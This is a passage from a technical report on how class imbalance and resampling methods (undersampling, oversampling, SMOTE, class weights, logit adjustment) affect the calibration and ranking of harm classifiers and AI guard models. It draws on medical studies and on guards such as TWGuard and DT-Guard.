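The constant shift occurs when builders drop or repeat examples because of their label, not when they choose examples by content. Suppose 10% of messages about weapons are harmful, and builders collect 50 times as many messages about weapons. The training set now contains more harmful examples, but 10% of the messages about weapons are still harmful, so the ideal score for such a message stays at 0.10.

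Selecting items by an older model's score works this way, as long as it happens before anyone labels them. OpenAI's active learning raised the share of undesired items from 3.4% to about 40%, a difference of 2.9 in log-odds. Subtracting 2.9 from every score to correct for this could make the scores far too low. A real classifier may still score somewhat too high after such selection, because it doesn't fit every kind of content perfectly.

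Some procedures use both label and content to decide which examples to drop. Suppose that builders keep every safe message about weapons, because these are near-misses, but only 1% of other safe messages. The shift in log-odds is zero for messages about weapons and 4.6 for the rest. A weapons message with a true probability of 10% still scores 0.10, while a message on another topic with a true probability of 1% now scores 0.50. The riskier message ranks lower, and adding the same constant to every log-odds score cannot restore the order. Builders who know how many safe messages of each kind they dropped can correct each kind separately.

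The inverse also only corrects scores to match the base rate of the pool that the builders started from. If someone had already removed safe items from that pool, leaving it with a higher base rate than live traffic, the corrected scores will still be too high.

### When the methods stop being equivalent

The formulas assume unlimited data and a classifier that can fit it perfectly. Real training departs from this in several ways.

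Undersampling discards information. Suppose that 200 of 990,000 safe messages quote a slur to criticise it. Keeping one in 99 safe messages leaves about two of these, and the classifier may learn that the slur always means harm. Weighting the classes instead would keep all 200. In one simulation by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, undersampling left about 25 patients with the outcome and 25 without it to fit a model with 24 predictors. Ordinary logistic regression failed to converge because, with so few patients, some combination of predictors could separate the two groups perfectly.

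Regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from relying heavily on any one feature, can also make undersampling and oversampling produce different classifiers. If 1% of 100,000 examples are harmful, balancing the classes leaves 2,000 examples with undersampling and 198,000 with oversampling. If the software adds up the errors instead of averaging them, the same penalty has 99 times as much weight relative to the data in the smaller set.

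A model that is too simple for the data has to choose which patterns to fit, and the class ratio affects that choice. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful and that a classifier can ask only one yes-or-no question:

| Question | Harmful messages with "yes" | Safe messages with "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the message contain a slur? | 50 of 100 | 50 of 9,900 |
| Is the account new? | 90 of 100 | 2,000 of 9,900 |

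The question about slurs gives the lower log loss on the original data, but the classifier switches to the question about accounts after balancing. This is because the 50 harmful messages without a slur now count 99 times as much, which gives the question about accounts the lower loss. The switch raises AUROC from 0.75 to 0.85. If the classifier flags every message with a "yes" answer, recall rises from 50% to 90%, but precision falls from 50% to 4%. In this example, balancing changes which feature the classifier uses as well as its scores. A model that could use both features would be less likely to switch.

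With very flexible models, by contrast, oversampling can shift scores by less than the formula predicts. For example, a deep decision tree can isolate 99 copies of a message in a small region where the score was already close to 1, and leave its other scores almost unchanged.

### How SMOTE changes the harmful class

Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, proposed the method as an improvement on repeating examples, which can lead a model to memorise them. It works on examples described by numbers:

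1. Take a harmful example.
2. Find its nearest harmful neighbours, usually five.
3. Pick one of these neighbours at random.
4. Pick a random number *u* between 0 and 1, and create a new example that lies that fraction of the way to the neighbour.
5. Label the new example harmful, and repeat until there are enough.

The formula is:

new example = original + *u* × (neighbour − original)

For example, suppose one harmful post comes from a 2-day-old account with 10 past reports, and its neighbour comes from a 10-day-old account with 6. If *u* is 0.25, the new example has 9 past reports and an account age of 4 days. Nobody wrote this post or checked that a post with these features would be harmful.

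Random undersampling and oversampling change the proportion of harmful examples but not, on average, what those examples look like. SMOTE changes both, because it creates new examples between a harmful message and one of its five nearest harmful neighbours. If a dataset contains only three coded threats, at least three of each one's five neighbours must be other kinds of harm, such as ordinary threats. At least about 60% of the new examples made from coded threats will therefore lie between a coded threat and another kind of harm, where some real messages may be safe.

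*SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data* (Blagus and Lusa, 2013) analyses SMOTE on data with many more features than examples. Each new example is a weighted average of an existing example and its neighbour, with weights 1 − *u* and *u*. In such data the two are almost unrelated, so the new example's variance is the original variance multiplied by the average of (1 − *u*)² + *u*², which is two-thirds. The harmful class keeps its average but becomes narrower, and the new examples resemble each other because many are made from the same original example.

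Blagus and Lusa found that adding synthetic examples of the rarer class had little effect on most classifiers, but it strongly biased those that label an item by its nearest neighbours towards that class. In a simulation with 80 training examples and 300 meaningless features, the nearest neighbour of every test item was a synthetic example. The classifier would have put every item in the rarer class, even though the original classes were almost balanced, with 45% of examples in the rarer one. The same could happen with a small category of harmful text if builders represent each text by several hundred numbers, as language models do, but Blagus and Lusa tested gene-expression data and simulations, not text.

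SMOTE also puts few new examples at the edge of the harmful class. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that the density of synthetic examples approaches zero near the edge of the region that real ones occupy. Unusual harmful items, which a classifier most needs help with, often lie there.

Subtracting a constant doesn't reliably repair the scores after SMOTE, because SMOTE changes the shape of the class. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested this correction on gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Average expected calibration error rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Isotonic regression, which learns a new mapping from scores to probabilities on separate data, reduced it to 0.026.

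### Evidence from medical risk models

Medicine offers the most careful tests of resampling, because doctors use the probabilities themselves. Researchers measure the overall error in the scores with the calibration intercept, the constant they would have to add to every log-odds to make the average predicted probability correct. Ideally, the intercept is 0. After balancing, it should be minus the shift in log-odds, which is −4.6 at a base rate of 1%.

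Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested logistic regression in 24 simulated settings, with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, training sets of 2,500 or 5,000 patients, and between 3 and 24 predictors. They simulated each setting 2,000 times and tested the models on 100,000 new patients. After undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, the median calibration intercepts were −4.5 or lower at a base rate of 1%, −2.1 or lower at 10% (−2.2 was predicted), and −0.7 or lower at 30% (−0.85 was predicted). Without resampling, the median intercepts were within 0.05 of zero. No resampling method gave a higher median AUROC than the unchanged data, and undersampling often gave a lower one.

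The same researchers then used data on 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without resampling. At a threshold of 0.5, the ordinary logistic model trained on the original data found only 31% of the malignant tumours. Results like this lead builders to resample. Either resampling or lowering the threshold to 0.192, the base rate in the training data, raised recall to between 69% and 75%.

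The difference appeared at other thresholds that doctors might choose. Suppose a hospital refers women for specialist surgery when their risk is at least 30%. If it used models trained on resampled data, it would refer so many women with benign tumours that referring nobody would be better, by the study's measure of benefits and drawbacks.

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended the test to other kinds of model. They simulated 18 settings, each 2,000 times, and compared 30 combinations of resampling method and model. On average, resampling never produced a better calibrated model than training the same kind of model on the original data. Nearly all the models trained on resampled data overestimated risk when the outcome was rare.

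The effect of resampling on ranking depended on the model. With a base rate of 2%, every resampling method improved AUROC for support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two classes, and for random forests, which average many decision trees. The same methods all lowered it for XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. Two methods that build undersampling into the model also overestimated risk and ranked patients less well than plain logistic regression.

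Carriero and colleagues warn that recalibration could not always correct the miscalibration caused by resampling. Their method only added a constant to the log-odds, so it could correct scores that were too high on average but not scores that were too extreme or not extreme enough. A more flexible method might have corrected more. Even so, after this simple recalibration, a few random forests and support vector machines trained on undersampled or oversampled data were slightly better calibrated than the same kinds of models trained without resampling.

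Simulated patients may be tidier than real ones, so Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten real datasets covering 605,842 patients. The share of patients who had the event ranged from 1.9% to 34.9% across datasets. Compared with training on the original data, AUROC typically fell by 0.002 with oversampling, 0.004 with undersampling and 0.01 with SMOTE. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a score and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), got worse by 0.029 to 0.080. For comparison, giving every patient a score of 0.04 when 4% have the event yields a Brier score of about 0.038.

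Their results by dataset also make it possible to check the log-odds formula on different kinds of model. The predicted intercepts in this table come from the base rates:

| Task and base rate | Model | Predicted intercept | No resampling | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, 11.1% | logistic regression | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
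| Reported diabetes, 13.9% | neural network | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, 4.0% | XGBoost | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, 4.0% | AutoGluon | −3.18 | 0.20 | −3.51 | −1.36 | −2.04 |
| Death within 48 hours, 4.6% | gradient boosting | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

Undersampling shifted the scores by roughly the predicted amount in every row. Oversampling and SMOTE did the same for logistic regression but sometimes shifted them much less for more flexible models, probably because those models learned the repeated or synthetic cases separately. Applying the formula to the oversampled model in the last row would overcorrect, giving a patient with a true risk of 50% a score of about 0.11.

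Resampling can also make ranking much worse in individual cases. For AutoGluon, a tool that combines several models automatically, AUROC for undiagnosed diabetes fell from 0.84 on the original data to 0.73 with SMOTE. The clearest gain came from undersampling, which raised a random forest's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 for predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, on a dataset with 3.7 million readings. But average precision fell from 0.22 to 0.19, and the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118.

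Some of the paper's figures are questionable. According to its summary, oversampling and undersampling lowered average precision by 0.1, but most of the individual results show a drop of about 0.01, so the decimal point may be in the wrong place. A Brier score of 0.35 for SMOTE in the 48-hour task is probably a misprint for 0.035. The model for cardiovascular death had an intercept of −3.30 even without resampling, which would make sense if its developers had already balanced the classes with weights, though the paper doesn't report this. These problems don't change the main finding, which the other datasets support.

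### Whether SMOTE's cost is worth paying

Liu agrees that resampling harms calibration but argues that SMOTE's benefits usually outweigh its small cost. Liu trained random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets, in which the commoner class was between 1.9 and 70 times as large as the rarer one. The averages were:

| Training data | Expected calibration error | AUROC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 |
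|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.052 | 0.850 | 0.530 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 | 0.533 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 | 0.546 |
| Oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 | 0.545 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 | 0.555 |
| SMOTE, then recalibration | 0.021 | 0.848 | 0.511 |

Undersampling has the best F1, so builders who looked only at F1 would choose it, even though it has by far the worst calibration. SMOTE appears to do little harm, but there are three reasons for caution.

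Four of the five datasets are only mildly imbalanced, with the rarer class making up at least 24% of each. The formula predicts a shift of about 1.2 or less for these, compared with 4.6 for a harm that makes up 1% of traffic. Oversampling also seems to affect the other scores of tree-based models less than those of logistic regression. In Andersen and colleagues' data on coronary artery disease, SMOTE raised the Brier score of a logistic regression from 0.089 to 0.198.

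The gain in ranking also disappeared when Liu recalibrated the scores. SMOTE with recalibration had an AUROC of 0.848, slightly below the 0.850 for the unchanged data. Part of the loss occurred because recalibration left less data for training the classifier. Still, in these results, SMOTE offers little benefit to builders who want both good probabilities and good ranking.

The third reason is that the paper's test of undersampling can't separate the effect of having few rows from the effect of changing the ratio. On the most imbalanced dataset, which had only 34 positive examples, undersampling raised expected calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the training set having only about 50 rows, because another balanced sample of the same size gave an error of 0.397. But that sample was also undersampled, so its ratio had changed too. The ratio alone could explain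 an error of that size, because a model that scored every example 0.5 would have an error of 0.486.

For another dataset, Liu reports that undersampling left about 18,700 training rows. But Liu also reports cutting this dataset to 8,000 rows, with 1,915 in the rarer class. With a fifth of the data held back for testing, undersampling would leave about 3,100 rows. The 18,700 figure fits the full public dataset of about 49,000 rows, so Liu may have mixed results from two versions of the data. The paper's ranking of the methods is plausible, but the exact numbers need to be replicated.

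A larger comparison suggests that the answer depends mostly on the model. Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, tested seven kinds of classifier on 73 datasets. They compared balancing with simply choosing the threshold that gave the best F1 on separate validation data:

| Model | AUROC, unchanged | AUROC, SMOTE | F1 at 0.5, unchanged | F1 at 0.5, SMOTE | F1 with chosen threshold, no SMOTE |
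|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.673 | 0.804 | 0.188 | 0.411 | 0.303 |
| Decision tree | 0.790 | 0.808 | 0.443 | 0.462 | 0.471 |
| XGBoost | 0.876 | 0.880 | 0.436 | 0.513 | 0.515 |
| CatBoost | 0.889 | 0.887 | 0.444 | 0.529 | 0.532 |

SMOTE substantially improved the weakest model, and moving the threshold could not match it. The best of the seven models was CatBoost, another form of gradient boosting. SMOTE raised CatBoost's F1 at the fixed threshold but did not improve its ranking, and moving the threshold gave the same F1 with less computation. Even with SMOTE, the weak models performed worse than CatBoost without it.

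This helps explain why earlier studies reached more favourable conclusions. Intharah and colleagues describe a 2019 benchmark by Kovács that tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets. SMOTE raised the average AUROC of a support vector machine from 0.857 to 0.900 and of a decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881. These gains in ranking are real, but the benchmark didn't include a strong tree ensemble, class weights or adjusted thresholds.

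Whether SMOTE appears to help depends on the metric. In a benchmark of 636 dataset-model pairs, Intharah and colleagues found that SMOTE did better than no resampling in 83.5% of pairs by G-mean, 61.8% by F1, 49.7% by AUROC and 34.3% by average precision. It made the Brier score worse in 74% of pairs.

G-mean is the square root of the product of recall and the share of safe items the classifier lets through. It doesn't include precision. In the earlier example with one yes-or-no question, switching the question from slurs to new accounts raises G-mean from 0.71 to 0.85, even though precision falls to 4%. With a random forest or gradient boosting, choosing a better threshold without resampling gave a G-mean about 0.04 higher than SMOTE did.

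Researchers who develop these methods have rarely checked for the damage to probabilities. Intharah and colleagues examined 71 empirical studies of SMOTE and related methods, and none reported a measure of calibration. Of the 69 that proposed a method, 68 found their own method best overall. The reviewers also read 110 applications of SMOTE in full, and only 2 assessed calibration. In a search of medical papers, they found 14 studies that had measured calibration after oversampling. Nine found that it got worse, four found no harm and one had mixed results.

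On this evidence, builders have little reason to use SMOTE with a strong model on tabular data. They can get any gain it brings at a fixed threshold more easily by moving the threshold, and SMOTE makes the predicted probabilities worse, usually without improving ranking. With a weak model, SMOTE can improve ranking enough to justify an extra recalibration step, though switching to a stronger model usually helps more.

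### When resampling still makes sense

The best argument for undersampling is that it shortens training. Phelps and colleagues point out that imbalanced datasets often have millions of rows, and complex models can take a long time to train on them. If 1% of a million messages are harmful, undersampling the safe ones to match leaves 20,000 messages. If the discarded messages are mostly repetitive, the classifier may learn nearly as much without them.

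Builders can stop short of a 1:1 ratio. Keeping a tenth of the safe messages would leave 109,000 messages in total, about a ninth of the full set, and the shift would be 2.3 instead of 4.6. Of the 200 messages that quote a slur to criticise it, about 20 would remain instead of two. Andersen and colleagues tested only 1:1 ratios and suggest that milder ones might do less harm. Liu varied the amount of SMOTE with gradient boosting and found that average expected calibration error rose steadily but only slightly, from 0.082 with no SMOTE to 0.089 at full balance.

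Resampling can also help if nobody can change the threshold, for example because an older moderation system always flags at 0.5. A classifier trained on data with a 1% base rate may then flag almost nothing. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations at that base rate, the median recall of models trained on unchanged data was 0%. For a strong model whose threshold is fixed, Elor and Averbuch-Elor recommend repeating examples from the rarer class, since SMOTE was no more effective. A class weight should have a similar effect, and it lets builders choose the trade-off. For example, a weight of 9 on harmful examples makes a score of 0.5 correspond to a true probability of 10%.

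Reports that balancing helped in practice don't always show which of these reasons applied. *Identification of acute kidney injury after non-cardiac surgery by machine learning* found that models trained on balanced data "considerably outperformed" those trained on unbalanced data. It reports balanced accuracy, F1 and AUROC for the final models. The first two can improve just because scores have moved past a fixed threshold, so a fair comparison would choose a threshold for each model separately.

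Builders who undersample should store *b*, the fraction of safe examples they kept, so they can apply the inverse formula later. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* proposes a similar correction for both random undersampling and oversampling. The inverse formula is exact only if the classifier has learned the undersampled data perfectly. Phelps and colleagues warn that the formula leaves any other error in place. A model that is overconfident on the undersampled data stays overconfident after the correction, so builders also need to check the corrected scores on labelled data with the original class ratio.

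## Class ratios in guard models and other neural classifiers

The formulas in the previous section assume that a classifier learns how often each kind of message is harmful. But a large neural network can fit the label of every training example exactly. It then makes no training errors, so a class weight, which makes some errors count more than others, has little effect. Guards are large neural networks, so the formulas could fail for them. Whether the formulas fail depends on how the builders change the class ratio and how long they train the guard.

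### Why class weights can fade

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, half of each. They weighted errors on one class up to 256 times as heavily as errors on the other. Early in training, this weighting strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), it no longer had any clear effect. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models gave the same label. The figure was 78% for models that differed only in their random starting point, though the comparison isn't quite even because each weighted result was a majority vote of nine runs.

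A small example shows why this happens. Suppose a classifier sees only one number, *x*, which is 1 for every harmful training message and −1 for every safe one:

log-odds = *a* × *x* + *b*

The boundary is where the log-odds are zero, at *x* = −*b*/*a*. Log loss never quite reaches zero, so training keeps increasing *a*, which makes every score more confident. If errors on harmful messages count *w* times, *b* settles at about half of ln *w*. With a weight of 99, that is 2.3:

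| *a* | *b* | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | −0.23 |
| 100 | 2.3 | −0.023 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | −0.0023 |

The weight still adds a constant to the log-odds, but the constant becomes negligible as the other term grows. The boundary ends up halfway between the two classes, where it would have been without the weight.

Repeating each harmful message 99 times would give the same result, because the copies all lie at the same point. Dropping safe messages, however, can have a lasting effect. If a few safe messages lie at 0.2, for example, the boundary settles at 0.6, halfway between them and the harmful messages, but it settles at 0 if undersampling happens to remove all of those few.

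Undersampling and class weights are nearly interchangeable for a simple model, but not for a network trained for a long time. When Byrd and Lipton removed many of the photographs of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and class weights meant to compensate did not restore the balance. They suggest undersampling instead of weights if the training set is large enough.

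Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved part of this for linear models. If a boundary exists that separates the two classes perfectly, weights change how fast training approaches the final boundary but not where that boundary is. Training can approach it very slowly. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/log(number of training steps), so halving the bound can mean going from 1,000 steps to a million.

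They also showed that weights still affect data that no boundary can separate. In moderation, this would include identical texts with different labels. In the earlier example, the best score for "do it tonight" alone was 0.05. A weight of 19 on harmful examples would raise it to 0.50, even in a network that memorises everything else.

Noisy labels alone don't have this effect. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class, and the weights still had little influence in the end, because every photograph was different and the network could memorise the wrong labels too. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the weights' influence, probably because it stops scores from growing ever more extreme. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore their influence.

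### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment corrects for the class ratio by adding a constant to the network's outputs instead of changing how much each error counts. A logit is a network's raw score for one class, and with two classes, the difference between the logits is the log-odds. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, describe one version that builders apply after ordinary training:

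adjusted logit = logit − τ × ln(class's share of the training data)

The number τ sets the strength of the correction. If τ is 1 and 1% of examples are harmful, the adjustment raises the log-odds of harm by 4.6. For a two-class classifier, this is the same as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01, and Menon and colleagues acknowledge that the idea is old. The adjustment is more useful when a classifier chooses between many categories, because each category gets its own constant.

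The method is designed to minimise the average of the per-class error rates, so builders who want a different trade-off between misses and false alarms need a different constant.

Menon and colleagues' other version changes the loss by adding τ × ln(class share) to each logit during training only. This lowers a rare class's logit relative to a common class's, so the network has to give a harmful example log-odds 4.6 higher to reach the same loss as it would without the change. The two versions give the same predictions for simple models with a single best solution, but they may not for neural networks.

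Later work found that the loss version can lose its effect in the same way as class weights. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Oymak and colleagues, 2021) proved that an additive constant inside the loss has no effect on the final boundary of a linear classifier if training continues long after the last training error. Multiplying the log-odds by a different factor for each class has a lasting effect because that effect grows with the scores. However, these factors can push the boundary the wrong way early in training, so Kini and colleagues combine them with additive constants.

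Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, agree that the loss version ends at the same boundary as ordinary training. In their analysis, subtracting the constant after training works well, but multiplicative factors sometimes fail badly. They disagree with Kini and colleagues partly because Kini and colleagues' theorem covers a classifier with a single score, whereas Mor and Carmon give each class its own score. In Mor and Carmon's setup, the factors have no effect on the final boundary when there are two classes. This setup is closer to that of most guards, which calculate separate logits for "safe" and "unsafe".

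No method was best in every case that Mor and Carmon studied. Adjustment after training worked best when all classes were equally easy to recognise or when the common ones were easier. A method that requires a wider margin around rare classes could do better in other cases. Their experiments used images, so the ranking may not hold for text guards.

Adjustment after training also depends on the quality of the original scores. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out that the correction is unbiased only if the scores match the true frequencies in the training data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the class shares a network has effectively learned can differ from the actual shares, and proposes estimating the learned shares from the network's predictions. If 1% of a guard's training data is harmful but its average score on similar data is 0.05,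 the correction based on that average would be ln 19, or 2.9, instead of ln 99, or 4.6.

### How long builders train guards

Class weights probably still affect most guards, because guards rarely train for close to 1,000 epochs. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, models with extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, although BERT fine-tuning typically lasts three or four. Among the guards discussed below, those with a reported training length were trained for one to five epochs.

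But the size of the effect may depend on how long the model is trained. A weight of 10 could shift scores by a different amount after five epochs than after one, even if nothing else changes. The previous section's inverse formula may therefore not recover the true probabilities.

### TWGuard with and without balancing

In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, an open guard model, at two class ratios, using prompts that reflect how people write in Taiwan. They trained one version on 16,267 prompts, 7.18% of them unsafe. For the other, they balanced the classes, which left 2,336 prompts. They tested both versions on 665 other prompts, 20% of them unsafe.

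| | Original ratio | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe training prompts | 1,168 | 1,168 |
| Safe training prompts | about 15,100 | 1,168 |
| Recall | 0.940 | 0.962 |
| False-positive rate | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Precision | 0.992 | 0.962 |
| F1 | 0.965 | 0.962 |
| AUPRC | 0.970 | 0.950 |

The test set contains 133 unsafe prompts and about 532 safe ones. The balanced guard therefore caught 128 unsafe prompts instead of 125 and flagged five safe prompts instead of one.

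These changes are in the expected direction. Keeping one safe prompt in 13 should raise the predicted log-odds that a prompt is unsafe by about 2.6, so the balanced guard should flag more prompts of both kinds. If this shift were the only change, the original guard would make the same decisions as the balanced one with a threshold of 0.07, and the two would have the same AUPRC. But the balanced guard's AUPRC was 0.02 lower, and its precision was lower at most levels of recall, so its ranking of prompts also seems to have become slightly worse.

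Chu and colleagues suggest that the original ratio worked better because it is closer to real traffic. Another possible explanation is that balancing removed 92% of the safe prompts, which left the guard far fewer examples of harmless content to learn from. Balancing may also have shortened training. The original guard trained for about one epoch in batches of 32 prompts, or roughly 508 updates. If the balanced guard also trained for one epoch, it received only 73 updates.

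Chance could also explain the difference. If the two guards were equally good, all four extra false alarms would come from the same guard one time in eight. Chu and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, which would show how much the results vary from run to run.

A cleaner test would train on all 16,267 prompts and give unsafe ones a weight of about 13. The weighting is intended to correct the class ratio as balancing does, but it would keep every safe prompt and leave the number of updates unchanged.

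The difference in false alarms could matter a great deal in use, even though F1 barely changed. Chu and colleagues describe 7.18% as a natural rate of unsafe prompts because it resembles the rate in another collection of chatbot conversations, but the natural rate could be much lower, judging by their own data. Of 21,012 distinct prompts to a Taiwanese chatbot, automatic filters selected 930 for review, and annotators found 48 of those unsafe, or about 0.2% of the total. The other unsafe examples came from an online forum or a language model. The chatbot's true rate is probably somewhat higher than 0.2%, because nobody reviewed the prompts that the filters did not select.

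If recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, precision at different base rates would be:

| Base rate | Original ratio | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (test set) | 99% | 96% |
| 7.18% | 97% | 89% |
| 0.23% | 53% | 19% |

These figures are rough because they rest on one false alarm for one guard and five for the other. They may also overstate how well both guards perform, because Chu and colleagues drew their safe examples from prompts that the filters had scored as low in toxicity. Such prompts are easier to recognise as safe than much of real traffic.

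### Six strategies and five classifiers

Mishra and colleagues faced a similar imbalance when they trained the five classifiers for their tests of partial responses, since only about 3.6% of the training pairs were harmful. For each classifier, they tried six strategies:

- ordinary training, with no correction;
- class weights;
- oversampling until 20% of pairs were harmful;
- undersampling to the same 20%;
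- a combination of weights and oversampling;
- focal loss, which reduces the influence of examples that the classifier already gets right with high confidence.

Raising the share of harmful pairs to 20% should shift the log-odds by about 1.9, compared with 3.3 for a 1:1 ratio. Undersampling to reach that share would keep about 4,400 of the roughly 28,600 safe training pairs, while oversampling would keep them all and repeat each harmful pair six or seven times.

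Mishra and colleagues chose the strategy with the highest recall on a validation set, and used F1 to decide between strategies whose recall was within 0.02 of the best:

| Classifier | Chosen strategy |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 prompt-injection detector | ordinary training |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | oversampling |
| Llama Guard 3 | class weights |
| WildGuard | oversampling |
| LAYA | focal loss |

No strategy was best for every classifier, and undersampling was never best. This is weak evidence about the strategies because the paper gives results only for the best strategy for each classifier. The others may have been far behind or almost equal. The validation set contained about 190 harmful pairs, so a difference of 0.02 in recall is about four pairs, and the standard error at a recall of 0.75 is about 0.03. A different random sample could easily have changed which strategies were best.

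Selecting by recall is also risky in principle, because a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall. Mishra and colleagues don't specify whether they measured recall at a threshold of 0.5 or first chose the best threshold for each strategy. At a threshold of 0.5, selecting by recall favours strategies that raise scores, whether or not they improve ranking. Choosing the best threshold for each strategy makes the comparison fairer.

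The final results of the five classifiers don't show which strategy is best either. Llama Guard 3 had by far the highest AUPRC, but it also differs from the others in size, earlier training or design, so class weights may explain little of its lead. The DeBERTa classifier reached an AUPRC of 0.683 without any correction, close to the 0.646 to 0.706 of the three classifiers that used oversampling or focal loss. This seems to conflict with the paper's statement that plain fine-tuning does not work well on such imbalanced data.

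This design suits the paper's aim of getting a good version of each classifier and then studying how much of a response it needs as input. Comparing the strategies would require AUPRC for all 30 combinations, ideally over several training runs.

### Ratios that builders choose without a test

Other builders pick a ratio close to balance and explain their reasons, but don't report trying another:

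| Guard | Harmful share of training data | Comparison with other ratios |
|---|---|---|
| TWGuard | 7% | one balanced version |
| Mishra and colleagues' classifiers | 4%, or 20% after resampling | six strategies, with results only for the winners |
| DT-Guard | 39%, plus 6% borderline | none reported |
| SafeThinker | 45% | none reported |

*SafeThinker* used 1.2 safe examples for every harmful one "to prevent class bias". Its classifier sends a prompt for closer checking if the probabilities for "harmful" and "safe" differ by no more than a set threshold. In tests with a threshold of 0.8, the system treated all 1,572 harmless prompts from a database-query benchmark as uncertain. At 0.7, it treated them all as safe, so the classifier must have given each prompt a probability of being harmful between about 0.10 and 0.15.

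Because so many scores fall in such a narrow band, a modest change in the class ratio could matter as much as the change in threshold. If the log-odds arithmetic holds for this classifier, training on two safe examples for every harmful one would lower the log-odds by about 0.5, enough to move all 1,572 prompts from uncertain to safe at the stricter setting.

In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) aimed for a ratio of 5.5 safe examples to 4 unsafe and 0.5 borderline. They wanted enough unsafe examples for the guard to learn from and enough safe ones to keep it from blocking harmless requests. After removing doubtful labels, they had 1.12 million examples, which balancing cut to 811,897. Their experiments compare versions of the guard with and without intent labels, written reasoning and extra training on difficult cases, but every version starts from the balanced data, so the experiments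 don't show the effect of balancing.

The extra training may also change the ratio. Liu and colleagues ran the guard three times on each training example and repeated the ones it got wrong every time, to give them extra weight. If most of these were unsafe, the effective share of unsafe examples in training was above 39%. The paper doesn't report how many were unsafe.

The ratio matters more for a guard like DT-Guard, which outputs a label instead of a score. An operator who relies on the label alone has no threshold to adjust, so the training ratio helps determine how many false alarms the guard raises. Average F1 on public benchmarks may be a poor guide to choosing the ratio. Liu and colleagues use ten prompt benchmarks, including SORRY-Bench, whose prompts are all unsafe by design, according to Mishra and colleagues. A guard that flagged every prompt would have a perfect F1 on it.

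### Balancing across kinds of harm

Liu and colleagues also balanced the unsafe examples across nine categories, so that common harms such as discrimination would not crowd out rarer ones. They report no results without this step, so its effect on each category is unknown.

Like other ways of dropping examples by both label and content, this can distort how messages on different subjects rank against each other. Suppose builders keep all the safe examples about discrimination but only a quarter of the unsafe ones. A message about discrimination with a 50% true probability of being unsafe would then score 0.20, while an equally risky message about weapons would still score 0.50.

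Builders can avoid this by dropping safe and unsafe examples on a subject at the same rate. The common harm then takes up less of the training data, but the proportion of harmful messages on that subject stays the same. This requires topic labels for safe examples too, which many datasets lack because their categories describe only harm.

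## Adding synthetic harmful examples

For some harms, builders have only a few real examples to repeat or reweight, so they have a language model write more, which is cheap. For *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated 791,283 short texts about 34 social groups for about $120 in fees and 40 GPU-hours, excluding the cost of labelling. A panel of six models judged about 14% of the texts hateful.

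### How generated examples differ from repeated ones

Repeating real harmful examples changes how often the classifier sees them, but not what they are like. If a share *g* of the harmful examples is generated, the classifier learns from a mixture:

harmful class in training = (1 − *g*) × real harmful content + *g* × generated harmful content

When *g* is large, the generator largely decides what harm looks like. Suppose a pool contains 80 open threats and 20 coded ones, along with safe messages that resemble each kind. Builders either use every harmful message ten times or add 900 generated threats, all of them open:

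| Kind of message | Harmful | Safe | Original score | Score after repeating | Score after generating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles an open threat | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Resembles a coded threat | 20 | 180 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Repeating harmful examples and generating new ones both produce 1,000 examples, but only repeating raises the score for the coded threats. The usual correction for the class ratio, dividing the odds by ten, restores both original scores after repeating but fails after generation, where it lowers the score for coded threats from 0.10 to 0.01.

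Language models refuse some requests to write harmful examples, which affects what the harmful class contains. In Zhang and colleagues' project, the share of prompts that produced usable text ranged from 12% for Claude 3 Haiku to 99% for Llama 3.1. If a model refuses often, the training data may contain the fewest examples of the worst harms.

### Templates, policies and matched pairs

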